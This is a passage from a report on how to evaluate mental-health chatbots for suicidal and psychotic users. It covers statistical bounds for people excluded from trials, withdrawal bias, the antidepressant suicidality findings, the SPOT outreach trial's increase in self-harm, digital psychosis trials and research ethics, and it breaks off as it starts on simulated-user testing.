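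### How far the overall effect could be from the measured one

Let p be the share of users whom the trial would have excluded. Among N users, (1 − p) × N are of the kind the trial included and p × N are of the kind it excluded. Adding up the effects on everyone and dividing by N gives:

average effect = (1 − p) × effect in those included + p × effect in those excluded

Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, use the same sum with three groups, separating people who were rare in the study from those who were well represented. At best, the trial gives the effect in those included, and usage data may give p. Neither gives the effect in those excluded, and very different values of that effect would fit the data equally well. Lu and Basu call it "unidentifiable".

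Even without data on the excluded group, a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone attempts suicide within a year, limits how large the product's effect on them could be. Suppose the product lowers the risk of an attempt by 2 percentage points among the people included. It could lower the risk in the excluded group by as much as 100 points, if everyone in it would attempt suicide without the product and nobody would with it. It could also raise their risk by as much as 100 points, if it caused an attempt in every one of them.

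If the excluded group makes up 10% of users, the included group contributes 0.9 × −2 = −1.8 points to the average, and the excluded group contributes anything from −10 to +10 points. The overall effect could therefore be anywhere from an 11.8-point reduction to an 8.2-point increase. This method of filling a gap with the best and worst possible values goes back to Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) and to independent work by Robins a year earlier.

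| Excluded share of users | Range for the overall effect on harm, in percentage points | Increase in harm among those excluded that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3.0 to −1.0 | None is large enough |
| 2% | −4.0 to +0.04 | 98 points |
| 5% | −6.9 to +3.1 | 38 points |
| 10% | −11.8 to +8.2 | 18 points |

The width of the range is always twice the excluded share. Enrolling more people like those already in the trial would make the 2-point estimate more precise but would not change this width. For the excluded group's own effect, the range is still −100 to +100 points, the same as before the trial.

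Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, study a related problem, in which some kinds of patient always or never receive a treatment and so have no comparison group. They show that such bounds can still establish whether the treatment helps on average if the share of these patients is small relative to the measured effect. In the example here, the group without a comparison would have to be under about 2% of users.

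Their bounds are half as wide for a group of the same size, because they have data on one of each patient's two possible outcomes, with or without the treatment. Clinical records from before the product's release could provide similar data for excluded users. If these showed that 5% of the excluded group would attempt suicide without the product, it could prevent attempts in at most that 5%. The overall range would shrink to between a 2.3-point reduction and a 7.7-point increase. Almost all of the improvement is at the favourable end, so the records would only slightly lower the upper limit on how much harm the product might do.

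An increase of 100 points is hardly believable, so an analyst can choose a narrower range and check whether the conclusion still holds. Lu and Basu recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis. If the effect on the excluded group lay between a 5-point reduction and a 10-point increase, the overall effect would be a reduction of 0.8 to 2.3 points. This result depends on the chosen range as much as on the trial, so the analyst has to justify the range.

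Even a reliable average benefit can hide serious harm to some users. If the product had a million users, 900,000 might resemble the people in the trial and 100,000 the people it excluded. If the product lowered the rate of suicide attempts by 2 percentage points in the first group and raised it by 10 points in the second, it would prevent 18,000 attempts and cause 10,000.

### What a count of zero rules out

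Small trials also leave a lot of uncertainty about the people they do include. If the true rate of a harm is r, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no events, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a trial the size of Therabot's, which gave 106 people a chatbot, recorded no suicide attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. It takes about 3,000 participants with no events to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 people harmed among a million users. The trial of the body dysmorphic disorder app recorded no attempts among its 80 participants, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3.7% over the trial's 12 weeks.

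Admitting a handful of people from an excluded group therefore achieves little by itself. If ten people with psychosis used a chatbot and none came to harm, the true rate could still be 26%. (The shortcut of 3 ÷ n is too rough for so few people, so this figure comes from the full calculation.)

The rule of three concerns how common a harm is. To find out whether the product causes it, researchers need to compare two groups, and this usually takes far more people. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. For two rates a and b, written as proportions, the number needed in each group is then approximately:

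n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

A large trial discussed in the next section had harm rates of 3.1% and 3.9% in two of its groups. Telling those rates apart takes about 8,300 people per group. For a rarer harm, distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 per group. A trial with 106 people per group could reliably detect an increase from 3.1% only if the rate rose to roughly 14%.

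### Why removing suicidal participants biases the result

Random assignment makes groups alike, on average, at the start of a trial. If researchers later remove people because of something the product may have influenced, the groups are no longer alike. The withdrawal rule in the Wellness Together Canada protocol creates this problem.

In the earlier example of that rule, the team withdrew 60 of the 1,000 people using the product and 30 of the 1,000 in the comparison group. Suppose each group had included 100 especially vulnerable people, and everyone withdrawn was among them. That leaves 40 vulnerable people among the 940 remaining users and 70 among the 970 remaining in the comparison group. If one in ten of the remaining vulnerable people later attempts suicide and nobody else does, the team records 4 attempts with the product (0.43%) and 7 without it (0.72%). The product appears to prevent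 suicide attempts even though it doubled the number of people with suicidal thoughts.

People who leave a trial voluntarily can cause the same problem. At a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010), Marc Stone of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pointed out that dropping out may be an early sign of suicidality. It may also be a sign of recovery, and the mixture can differ between the drug and placebo groups.

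A team can avoid much of this bias by continuing to follow participants who stop using the product. It can stop a suicidal participant from using the chatbot, arrange care, and still record what happens afterwards. It then compares all participants by the group they were randomly assigned to. However, the result describes a product that somebody takes away when a user becomes suicidal, and most people who use a chatbot at home have nobody to do that.

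### What the antidepressant trials revealed

Pooling trials can reveal a rare harm that each trial is too small to detect. In 2004, the FDA pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in roughly 4,600 children and adolescents, and published the analysis in 2006. According to the Institute of Medicine's summary, none of the trials recorded a death by suicide, and only one had found a significant link between the drugs and suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In the pooled data, the odds of such thoughts or behaviour were about twice as high with an antidepressant as with a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1 times).

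*Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* gives the rates as approximately 4% with the drugs and 2% with a placebo. By the formula above, telling these apart takes about 1,140 people per group, but the average trial had about 190 participants in all. On 15 October 2004, the FDA ordered drug companies to put a boxed warning on antidepressants, according to *Suicide in pediatrics*.

Most of the trials had excluded young people at high risk of suicide. Joel Greenhouse, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the adolescents in the trials with a nationally representative survey and found significantly more suicidality in the survey. *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* adds that almost all such trials exclude anyone with a recent suicide attempt, although an attempt is a common reason for starting an antidepressant. The doubling was therefore found in lower-risk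 patients, while many people who receive these drugs are at higher risk.

In *Selection criteria and generalizability within the counterfactual framework*, Weisberg, Hayden and Pontes (2009) used a model of the selection process to show that this kind of exclusion can exaggerate a drug's relative risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 are at low risk and 100 at high risk. The drug raises the rate of suicidality from 2% to 4% in the low-risk patients, but lowers it from 40% to 20% in the high-risk patients by relieving their depression. Overall, 58 of the 1,000 become suicidal without the drug and 56 with it. A trial of only the low-risk patients would correctly find that the drug doubles their risk, even though it makes almost no difference across the whole group.

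The result in low-risk patients could also underestimate the overall increase. If the drug instead raised the rate among high-risk patients from 40% to 60%, 96 of the 1,000 would become suicidal. The overall increase would be 3.8 percentage points, almost twice the 2 points measured in low-risk patients. We cannot tell which of these possibilities is true from trials of low-risk patients alone.

Observational studies did not settle the question either. At the workshop, Robert Valuck of the University of Colorado described a study of 10,500 people who had attempted suicide and nearly 42,000 who had not. Antidepressants appeared protective after adjustment for depression severity. Tom Laughren of the FDA cited another study that found a link in young people but not in adults, as the agency had.

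Another weakness was that most trials relied on patients to report suicidal events unprompted. *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* cites a comparison in which systematic questioning found 2.5 times as many. Patients with side effects might also have been more likely to mention suicidal thoughts, which would exaggerate the difference between drug and placebo. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* describes a later analysis that included more trials and found a smaller increase of 0.7 percentage points, or one additional case for every 143 young people treated, compared with one in every eight who benefited from treatment.

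The evidence of harm in lower-risk patients was still strong enough to justify a warning, and it was obtained without having to enrol high-risk patients. A similar analysis of mental-health chatbots would need trials that count the same events in the same way. Few of the digital trials in Rennick-Egglestone's registry sample reported even a count of adverse events in their main findings.

### Assumptions that could justify extrapolation

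Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, tested ways to estimate an effect in people missing from trial data, using a case where they already knew the answer. They took a trial that had offered people tests for sexually transmitted infections, either with a home kit or at a clinic. They deleted the women from the data and tried to estimate the effect for a simulated clinic population in which 57% of patients were women.

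Adding a model of how women's responses differ from men's answered the clinic's question accurately, provided the model was good. Limiting the conclusion to men left the question unanswered, and ignoring gender gave an inaccurate answer. However, the accurate model relied on the women's data that Zivich and colleagues had deleted, and researchers have no such data on a group that every trial has excluded.

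Zivich and colleagues point out that applying the trial's effect to everyone without adjustment assumes that the difference between included and excluded people is exactly zero, so it isn't the cautious choice it may appear to be. Researchers could instead make several other assumptions, each of which they can at least partly check.

| Assumption | What it would allow | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
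| People with the same recorded characteristics respond alike | Applying the trial's effect after adjusting for those characteristics | Enrol a small, closely monitored group from just beyond the cutoff |
| The product changes everyone's risk by the same proportion | Applying that proportion to the excluded group's usual risk | See whether the proportion is the same in low-risk and moderate-risk participants |
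| A trend continues beyond the cutoff | Extending the trend from milder to more severe symptoms | Raise the cutoff one step and compare the result with the prediction |
| The effects of two conditions add up | Inferring the effect in people with both conditions from people with one | Enrol some people who have both |
| Researchers know how the product helps or harms | Modelling the excluded group from outside evidence | Test each step of the proposed mechanism separately |

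The assumption about two conditions comes from *Generalizing Couple-Randomized Trials Under Limited Overlap and Missing Partner Linkage* (2026), which develops it for couples in which one or both partners have diabetes. It could also apply to people who are both suicidal and psychotic. Suppose a chatbot lowers the risk of harm by 2 points in people with neither condition, lowers it by 1 point in people who are only suicidal, and raises it by 3 points in people who are only psychotic. Suicidality makes the effect 1 point worse and psychosis 5 points worse. Adding both changes to the original 2-point reduction predicts a 4-point increase for people with both conditions. If the conditions make each other worse, the true increase will be larger, and a trial that excluded people with both could not reveal the error.

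A trend among trial participants may not continue in the people the trial excluded. If an app lowers a symptom score by 3 points in people who answer 0 on item 9 (suicidal thoughts) and by 2 points in those who answer 1, a straight line predicts a 1-point benefit for those who answer 2. The same two results would also fit an app that harms people who answer 2.

Data from outside the trial offer other checks. *The Use of Propensity Scores to Assess the Generalizability of Results* (Stuart, Cole and colleagues, 2010) weighted a trial's control group to resemble the wider population, then compared its outcomes with those observed in that population. A mismatch suggests that the groups differ in some way nobody has recorded, but a match is less informative because people who have similar outcomes without a product may still respond differently to it.

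*Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) also recommends comparing the extrapolated effect with an estimate from an observational study of people outside the trial, where such data exist. The two estimates rely on different assumptions, so agreement between them would be more reassuring than either alone.

Extrapolation is easier to defend for suicidal thoughts than for psychosis. Suicidal thoughts vary in severity, and some trials admit people with milder ones, so researchers can move the severity cutoff gradually and test each prediction. Trials that exclude everyone with a psychotic disorder provide no milder cases to extrapolate from. For people with psychosis, researchers must therefore argue largely from the mechanism, starting with how a chatbot replies when someone describes a delusion.

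## Trials that enrolled people at risk

Suicidal and psychotic people can be studied ethically, and several teams have enrolled them in trials, so researchers do not have to rely on extrapolation. The largest of these trials, the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (SPOT), included 18,882 outpatients in the United States who had frequent thoughts of death or self-harm. Those offered a short online version of an effective therapy harmed themselves more often than those who received only their usual care. A small trial of volunteers would almost certainly have missed this sign of harm.

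### How the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial worked

The health systems in the trial already asked patients to fill in the PHQ-9 at mental-health visits and at primary-care visits for depression. Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) explained in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* that a computer program searched the records every week for adults who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" to item 9. Ines, the hypothetical chatbot user described earlier, would score only 1 on that item, so SPOT would have excluded her because her risk was too low.

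The trial had few other entry conditions. Patients had to be insured with the health system, so that its records would capture later self-harm, and to have used its online messaging in the past year. The team excluded people with dementia or a developmental disability, people who needed an interpreter, and people who had asked not to receive research invitations. The protocol lists no exclusion for psychosis, a suicide plan or a past attempt. Simon and Shortreed's presentation of the results, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, reported that about one in ten patients had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and about one in ten had been in hospital for their mental health in the past year.

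The computer assigned patients to groups before anyone asked for their consent, which is called a modified Zelen design. A third of them continued with their usual care and never heard from the study team. The others received an online message that described one of two programmes and stated that it was part of a research study and that they could refuse. People who did not answer received reminders and up to two more invitations over the next eight weeks. The analysis compared everyone by assigned group, including those who never replied. A health system deciding whether to offer a programme needs to know what happens to everyone it would contact, which a trial of willing volunteers cannot show.

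Patients in the first programme, care management, answered questions from the Columbia scale through the messaging system at regular intervals. A mental-health clinician then recommended how soon they should see their own provider, from within a month for the mildest suicidal thoughts to within two working days for a specific plan.

The second programme taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which reduces repeated self-harm through structured individual and group sessions. The online version kept four of its skills:

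- mindfulness, or observing without judging
- mindfulness of a current painful emotion
- opposite action, which means acting against the urge that an emotion brings
- paced breathing

Patients watched videos by clinicians and by people who had been suicidal, and a coach sent messages encouraging them to practise. They had no group sessions. Both programmes lasted up to 12 months and were added to usual care.

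### More self-harm with online skills training

The team searched health records and death certificates for each patient's first act of self-harm, fatal or not, over 18 months. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), the main report in the medical journal JAMA, reported that 540 people had harmed themselves, 45 of whom died.

| Group | People analysed | People who harmed themselves | Estimated risk over 18 months | Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) |
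|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | 3.1% | |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Online skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The percentages are higher than the counts alone would give, apparently because they allow for the 28% of patients whom the team could not follow for the full 18 months. (The abstract prints 3.27% for usual care, which seems to be a misprint. Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) gives 3.10%.)

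A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so 1.29 means self-harm occurred at a 29% higher rate. The intervals are 97.5% rather than the usual 95% because the team made two comparisons and split the allowed 5% chance of a false positive between them. In absolute terms, about one more person harmed themselves for every 120 offered skills training.

Chance could still account for some of the 29% increase. The lower end of the interval is an increase of only 2%, and SPOT had about 6,200 people per group, fewer than the 8,300 needed to tell these two rates apart reliably. Statistically significant results from studies that are somewhat too small tend to exaggerate the effect, so the true increase may well be smaller. The trial gives firmer evidence against a worthwhile benefit. The health systems had said they were unlikely to adopt a programme unless it cut the risk by about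 a quarter, and both intervals rule out a reduction that large.

### Why skills training might have increased self-harm

The programme may have changed how much self-harm was recorded. People in contact with a coach might be more willing to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. The investigators had planned two checks for this. They first counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, where people have less choice about seeking care. The hazard ratio for skills training was then 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91), about the same as before, which suggests that greater willingness to seek help was not the whole explanation. They then added injuries and poisonings not originally recorded as self-harm, and the ratio fell to 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). Patients in the programme could have been more likely to say that their injuries were deliberate, but adding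 some true accidents to every group would also shrink the difference. Neither result is statistically significant on its own.

Another possibility is that the programme discouraged people. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* reports that the investigators suggested such limited programmes may have disappointed some patients and left them "more discouraged" than before. Someone who has thought about suicide most days for two weeks and is given a breathing exercise may conclude that no better help is available.

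The pattern of use fits this explanation. About 39% of the patients offered skills training tried it, but two-thirds of them stopped within three months, and only 2% of those offered it continued beyond nine months. Of the 31% who took up care management, only about a sixth stopped within three months. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reported that, in both programmes, self-harm was most common among people who started and soon stopped (about 1,650 in skills training and about 315 in care management).

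However, these people were not a random sample. Patients who are getting worse may try whatever they are offered and then give up on it, in which case stopping would be a sign of their risk rather than a cause. Simon and colleagues had warned in the protocol that any comparison by actual participation "would certainly be biased". Comparing the randomised groups avoids this problem but cannot identify which patients the programme harmed.

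The Mental Elf blames the selection of skills, comparing taking four skills out of DBT to picking a few questions from a questionnaire and expecting them to work as well as the whole. This would explain a lack of benefit, but an incomplete therapy is not necessarily harmful, so explaining harm also requires something else, such as discouragement. The programme does not seem to have displaced other treatment, because the groups used similar amounts of mental-health care outside the study.

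Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University questioned the choice of patients in an editorial that Gratzer, a psychiatrist who writes a newsletter on new research, quotes at length. They argued that most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves, so the trial probably had too little statistical power. That is a good reason to doubt that SPOT could have detected a small benefit. It is a weaker explanation for the apparent harm, although low power may have inflated its size. Stanley and Dixon also suggested that the problem may have been how the health systems delivered the programmes, rather than the therapies themselves. The debate continued in JAMA's correspondence, where Simon, Richards and Boggs replied that June in *Effect of Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022).

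For the safety of digital products, how hard the harm was to see matters more than which explanation is right. The content came from a proven therapy, clinicians and former patients helped design it, and none of it looks dangerous to read. In a trial with 200 people in each group, about six cases of self-harm would have been expected with usual care and eight with skills training, a difference nobody would have noticed. Simon and Shortreed ask, "Did we skip a step?" Trials of full DBT had enrolled a few hundred motivated people, and SPOT went directly to offering a much weaker treatment to many thousands who had not asked for help.

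The result does not carry over directly to chatbots. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022) points out that all the patients in SPOT had access to specialist mental-health care. Many people who confide in a chatbot do not have that access. Gregory Simon, who led the trial, thought the lack of real-time feedback was a central problem, because the team could not tell how patients were reacting to its messages. A chatbot gets a reply to each message, so it could respond to a user's disappointment if its developers have trained it to, but it could also keep a discouraged person talking for hours.

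### Suicide-prevention programmes for volunteers

Smaller trials of people who chose to take part had more favourable results. Torok, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prevention using self-guided digital interventions*, pooled 16 trials with 4,398 participants. People who used an app or online programme without professional support ended with slightly less severe suicidal thoughts than the control groups. Later reviews of overlapping sets of trials mostly had similar results.

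| Review | Trials | Average reduction in suicidal thoughts, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Torok and colleagues | 16 | 0.18 (0.10 to 0.27) |
| Burr and colleagues | 16 | 0.11 (0 to 0.23) |
| *Digital Interventions for Symptoms of Borderline Personality Disorder* | 18 | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25) |
| *Effects of Digital Psychotherapy on Suicide* | 8 | 0.48 (0.38 to 0.58) |

The large effect in *Effects of Digital Psychotherapy on Suicide* is an average across a small set of trials whose results varied widely, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular programme. The estimate in *Digital Interventions for Symptoms of Borderline Personality Disorder* is closer to the others. But across the 20 studies of suicidal thoughts in that review, only 66% of participants provided data after treatment, and the missing third may include the people who did worst.

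Much of the apparent benefit depends on what the control group received. In *Digital Interventions for Suicide Prevention*, Burr, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a reduction of 0.28 standard deviations compared with a waiting list. They found no benefit compared with usual care or another activity, such as a general health website, and the estimates slightly favoured the control groups. People on a waiting list know they are not yet getting help, which may keep them feeling worse. Some newer trials avoid this problem. In *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, for instance, Torok, McGillivray and colleagues gave the control group a sham app.

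These results are still mildly reassuring about safety. The comparison with other activities makes it unlikely that the programmes worsened suicidal thoughts by more than about 0.12 standard deviations on average. The comparison with usual care is less precise and is compatible with a worsening of up to 0.31. Burr and colleagues found no benefit for adolescents either, with a range from a slight improvement to a worsening of 0.26.

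None of this contradicts SPOT, which measured self-harm rather than the suicidal thoughts measured in the pooled trials. Only about a third of the trials in the review by Burr and colleagues reported on suicidal behaviour, too few to pool. More than half had under 200 participants, so they could not have detected an increase in self-harm like the one in SPOT. Their participants had also looked for a programme or agreed to try one, whereas most of the patients invited in SPOT never took up the offer.

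Torok and colleagues also found that programmes aimed at suicidal thoughts reduced those thoughts by 0.23 standard deviations. For programmes aimed at depression, the estimated reduction was 0.12 standard deviations, which is compatible with no effect. The difference between the two estimates could be chance, but developers of depression apps cannot assume that their products also help with suicidal thoughts. Most have not checked whether they do, and Torok and colleagues had to discard 104 of the 164 papers they read in full because the trials had reported no data on suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

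Digital mental-health trials have been able to recruit suicidal people. *Efficacy of BrighterSide, a Self-Guided App for Suicidal Ideation* (Josifovski, Torok and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that enrolled 550 Australian adults with recent suicidal thoughts. A Belgian trial in the Torok review enrolled 724 people.

### A treatment trial with a narrower exclusion

The trial of the body dysmorphic disorder app excluded people only for active suicidal thoughts in the past month, so it came closer to testing an ordinary mental-health product. About 40% of its participants had had such thoughts at some time in their lives, and a quarter had wished to be dead in the month before they joined.

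During the trial, 42.5% of participants reported that life felt empty or that they were thinking about death or suicide. Most of them had had such thoughts before. Three participants had them for the first time, and one had worse thoughts than ever before. Nobody reported making a suicide plan.

Jaroszewski and colleagues conclude that including people with most forms of past suicidality may be safe and feasible. Their data support this for a trial with weekly checks and clinicians on call, but do not show whether the app itself raised or lowered risk, because the analysis combined weeks when participants were using the app with weeks when some were still waiting for it.

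The study is more useful for deciding whom to monitor. Participants who had once attempted suicide had about 11 times the odds of repeated thoughts of death or suicide in a week as other participants, although the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 59. Once the team adjusted for other characteristics, a past attempt no longer clearly predicted such thoughts. Even the best model made many mistakes. If researchers cannot predict who will become suicidal, they have a better case for monitoring all participants than for excluding those with a past attempt.

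### Digital treatments for psychosis

Some large digital trials have also enrolled only people with psychosis. In *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (2024), Garety, Edwards and colleagues enrolled 345 people who heard distressing voices. In the therapy, participants helped create a computer-generated face and voice to represent a voice they heard. A therapist then spoke as this avatar and, over several sessions, let the participant gain more control over the exchange. After 16 weeks, people who had received a brief or extended version of the therapy were less distressed by their voices than people who had only their usual care. By 28 weeks the difference in distress was no longer clear, though the extended version still reduced how often people heard voices. The team attributed no serious adverse events to the treatment.

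A second trial, gameChange, tested virtual-reality therapy for people with psychosis who were afraid to go out. Freeman, Lambe and colleagues (2022) assigned 346 patients to the therapy plus usual care or to usual care alone (*Automated virtual reality therapy to treat agoraphobic avoidance and distress in patients with psychosis*). A virtual coach guided patients through scenes such as a café or a bus, with a member of staff present. The therapy produced small average improvements after six weeks. Nine patients in the therapy group and seven in the control group had serious adverse events, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

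Patients with the most severe fears and avoidance benefited most from gameChange. If the team had admitted only milder cases, as a cautious protocol might have required, it would have underestimated the treatment's benefit.

Both trials show that people with psychosis can take part in digital research safely, but they provide little evidence about open-ended chatbots. A trained therapist supplied the avatar's words, and the gameChange coach followed a script, so neither product could generate an answer of its own that confirmed a delusion.

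The same limit applies to the suicide-prevention reviews. Burr and colleagues searched for trials published before January 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The trials of Therabot, Woebot and the Swedish coaches did test language models, but each team excluded at least some people because of suicide risk. In the study of the Sona chatbot, clinicians monitored people with suicidal thoughts, but the contact rates measure the rescue system, not the chatbot's effect on users. There is therefore still no evidence from randomised trials on generative chatbots in people who are acutely suicidal or psychotic.

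### Safeguards that made these trials possible

Among the internet-based suicide studies that Bailey and colleagues reviewed, teams handled rising risk in quite different ways.

| Participants | Who was too unwell to join | What happened when risk rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults using online self-help | People with severe suicidal thoughts or severe depression | A psychologist phoned, and contacted the person's doctor if nobody answered |
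| Australian adults using online self-help | People with a suicide attempt in the past month or any history of a psychotic disorder | A message asked the person to ring a crisis service; after two days, the service rang anyone who had left a number |
| Indigenous Australians using an app | People with active suicidal intent or a psychotic disorder | Staff phoned everyone for a safety check after three weeks, and the waiting-list group again after nine |
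| US adults with suicidal thoughts and heavy drinking | People with bipolar I disorder or a psychotic disorder | Staff phoned anyone whose weekly answers showed high or increased risk |
| Australian school students | Students with psychotic symptoms or an intellectual disability | School staff assessed anyone who reported current suicidal thoughts in a weekly check |

The second of these trials let people take part without giving any contact details. This attracts users who value anonymity and makes the trial closer to ordinary chatbot use, but it also means the team can do no more for some participants than send them a message.

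Another common tool is a safety plan, in which the participant and a clinician write down warning signs, ways of coping, people to call and steps to keep dangerous items out of reach. In the body dysmorphic disorder trial, clinicians made or reviewed such a plan with the participants they reached after an alert. That team also learned that one of its safeguards was badly designed. The app told people with even mild suicidal thoughts to seek professional help without delay and to go to an emergency room if they felt unsafe. Jaroszewski and colleagues now recommend against sending everyone with suicidal thoughts to hospital, since most do not need it and the advice could make some people worse.

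Many teams do less, or at least report less. Hudson, Read-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How the risk of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury is assessed*, reviewed 89 trials of treatments for depression in young people. Only 36 of the trial reports described any monitoring of suicide or self-harm risk during the trial. Some teams used a gentler alternative to a fixed cutoff at the start. In one trial, a professional spoke to every adolescent who reported wanting to end their life, and the team excluded only those still judged to be at high risk, who made up 0.3% of candidates.

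Large trials also need rules for stopping. In a small trial, staff can investigate whether the treatment caused each suicide attempt. SPOT's investigators expected several hundred attempts and argued that they could tell whether the treatment was causing them only by comparing rates between the groups, not by reviewing each case. An independent safety board therefore compared the groups three times a year.

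This system nearly failed because of a well-meant privacy rule. An ethics board had ruled that the interim comparisons could not use the outcomes of people who had actively refused a programme, and those people had the lowest risk of self-harm. The usual-care group had received no invitations, so it had no refusals to exclude. The rule therefore removed low-risk people only from the programme groups, which made both programmes look more dangerous than they were.

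At the last scheduled interim check, the difference in self-harm between groups exceeded the safety threshold. When programmers repeated the comparison with everyone included, the difference fell below the threshold, and the board recommended that the trial continue. The final analysis, with complete data, found an increase in self-harm. Simon and Shortreed conclude that interim checks should include every randomised participant.

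Even a well-designed stopping rule works slowly when the outcome is rare. Records of a suicide attempt could take three months or more to reach the SPOT team, who expected to finish enrolment before they had full results for half the participants. The safety board could therefore protect future patients better than those already in the trial.

### Whether asking about suicide does harm

All these safeguards rely on asking people about suicide, and some ethics boards worry that the question could plant the idea. Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, tested this with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They gave half the students a survey that included questions about suicide and the other half the same survey without them. Two days later, they asked all the students about suicide. Students who had already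 answered the questions were no more distressed and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than those who had not. Among students who had attempted suicide before, those asked in the first survey seemed slightly better off.

*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults, including some patients at high risk. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among participants who were asked about suicide.

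SPOT provides further evidence on whether asking about suicide does harm, with a more serious outcome, self-harm. Its care-management programme consisted largely of repeatedly asking very suicidal people about suicide and following up their answers. Self-harm was 7% more frequent than with usual care, which is well within chance, but the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 37%. Fewer than a third of the patients took part, which would dilute any effect, and the follow-up may have offset some harm from the questions. The evidence as a whole gives researchers no reason to avoid asking about suicide, but it is weaker on what happens when software asks every week and nobody responds to the answers.

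### What the ethics of research allows

Earlier versions of the *Declaration of Helsinki*, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, mainly protected vulnerable people from researchers. The 2024 revision adds that excluding them can also harm them, and that researchers must weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. Researchers should still enrol people in a particularly vulnerable situation only if they could not do the study with less vulnerable people, or if exclusion would worsen existing disparities. Studies of how chatbots affect suicidal or psychotic users can meet the first condition, because a trial of lower-risk people would leave those effects unknown.

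The declaration gives no method for this weighing. SPOT is a useful precedent because its investigators had to argue the case in detail before ethics boards and US federal officials. Federal rules allowed them to randomise patients without consent only if the research involved no more than minimal risk. Some patients in the study were almost certain to die by suicide, which seemed to rule this out, but the investigators answered that the rules cover only the risk added by the research, not the danger patients already faced. The usual-care group received the same care they would have received without a study, and the other groups received an offer they were free to ignore.

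The argument that the trial posed minimal risk was reasonable, but one of the offers may have increased self-harm. Without a trial, a health system could have introduced the same skills course for all its patients, based on the evidence for full DBT, and nobody would have learned of the possible harm. The result is therefore not proof that suicidal people should never be in trials. The lesson for ethics boards is that "minimal risk" was a prediction about the programme, and trials that rely on such predictions need independent monitoring, as SPOT had.

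Under the principle of clinical equipoise, which Benjamin Freedman set out in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), random assignment is ethically acceptable when experts genuinely disagree about which option is better. An individual doctor may have a preference, as long as the profession has not settled the matter. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should give a suicidal user a helpline number at once or first ask what has happened, but not about whether it should help someone choose a method of suicide.

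Consent is harder in psychosis, but a diagnosis alone does not show whether someone can give it. Capacity to consent means being able to understand the relevant information, see how it applies to oneself, reason about it and express a choice. In *Decisional capacity for informed consent in schizophrenia research* (2000), Carpenter, Gold and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia did worse than healthy volunteers on a test of these abilities. After the researchers taught them about the study, they scored about as well as the volunteers. Many people who seem unable to consent may therefore need a better explanation.

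Capacity to consent could be especially hard to assess in a chatbot trial. A man who believes that an AI system is sending him secret instructions might recite the study's purpose perfectly and still think that his invitation was one of those instructions. He understands the information but cannot see how it applies to him. A researcher would have to ask what he believes about the chatbot, and ask again during the trial, because capacity can change from week to week.

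These principles rule out some experiments. Even with consent, researchers may not show a suicidal person a reply they believe is harmful in order to measure the damage, or assign someone with delusions to a chatbot known to agree with delusions. They also may not withhold care that participants would otherwise receive, or watch a crisis unfold without responding.

Researchers can still offer suicidal people support in addition to their usual care, compare two responses that experts consider equally defensible, or follow people who have already chosen to use a chatbot. They can also start with a small, closely supervised group and widen the entry rules as evidence accumulates, a step that SPOT's investigators suspected they had skipped. No trial can deliberately expose patients to harmful replies, but researchers can test without patients whether a chatbot would write them.

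## Tests with simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a given condition and aim. Researchers can have it tell a chatbot that it wants to die, or that its colleagues are poisoning it, and then read the chatbot's replies. No real person is harmed by a bad reply, so these tests can include simulated versions of the people whom trials exclude.

### How a test runs

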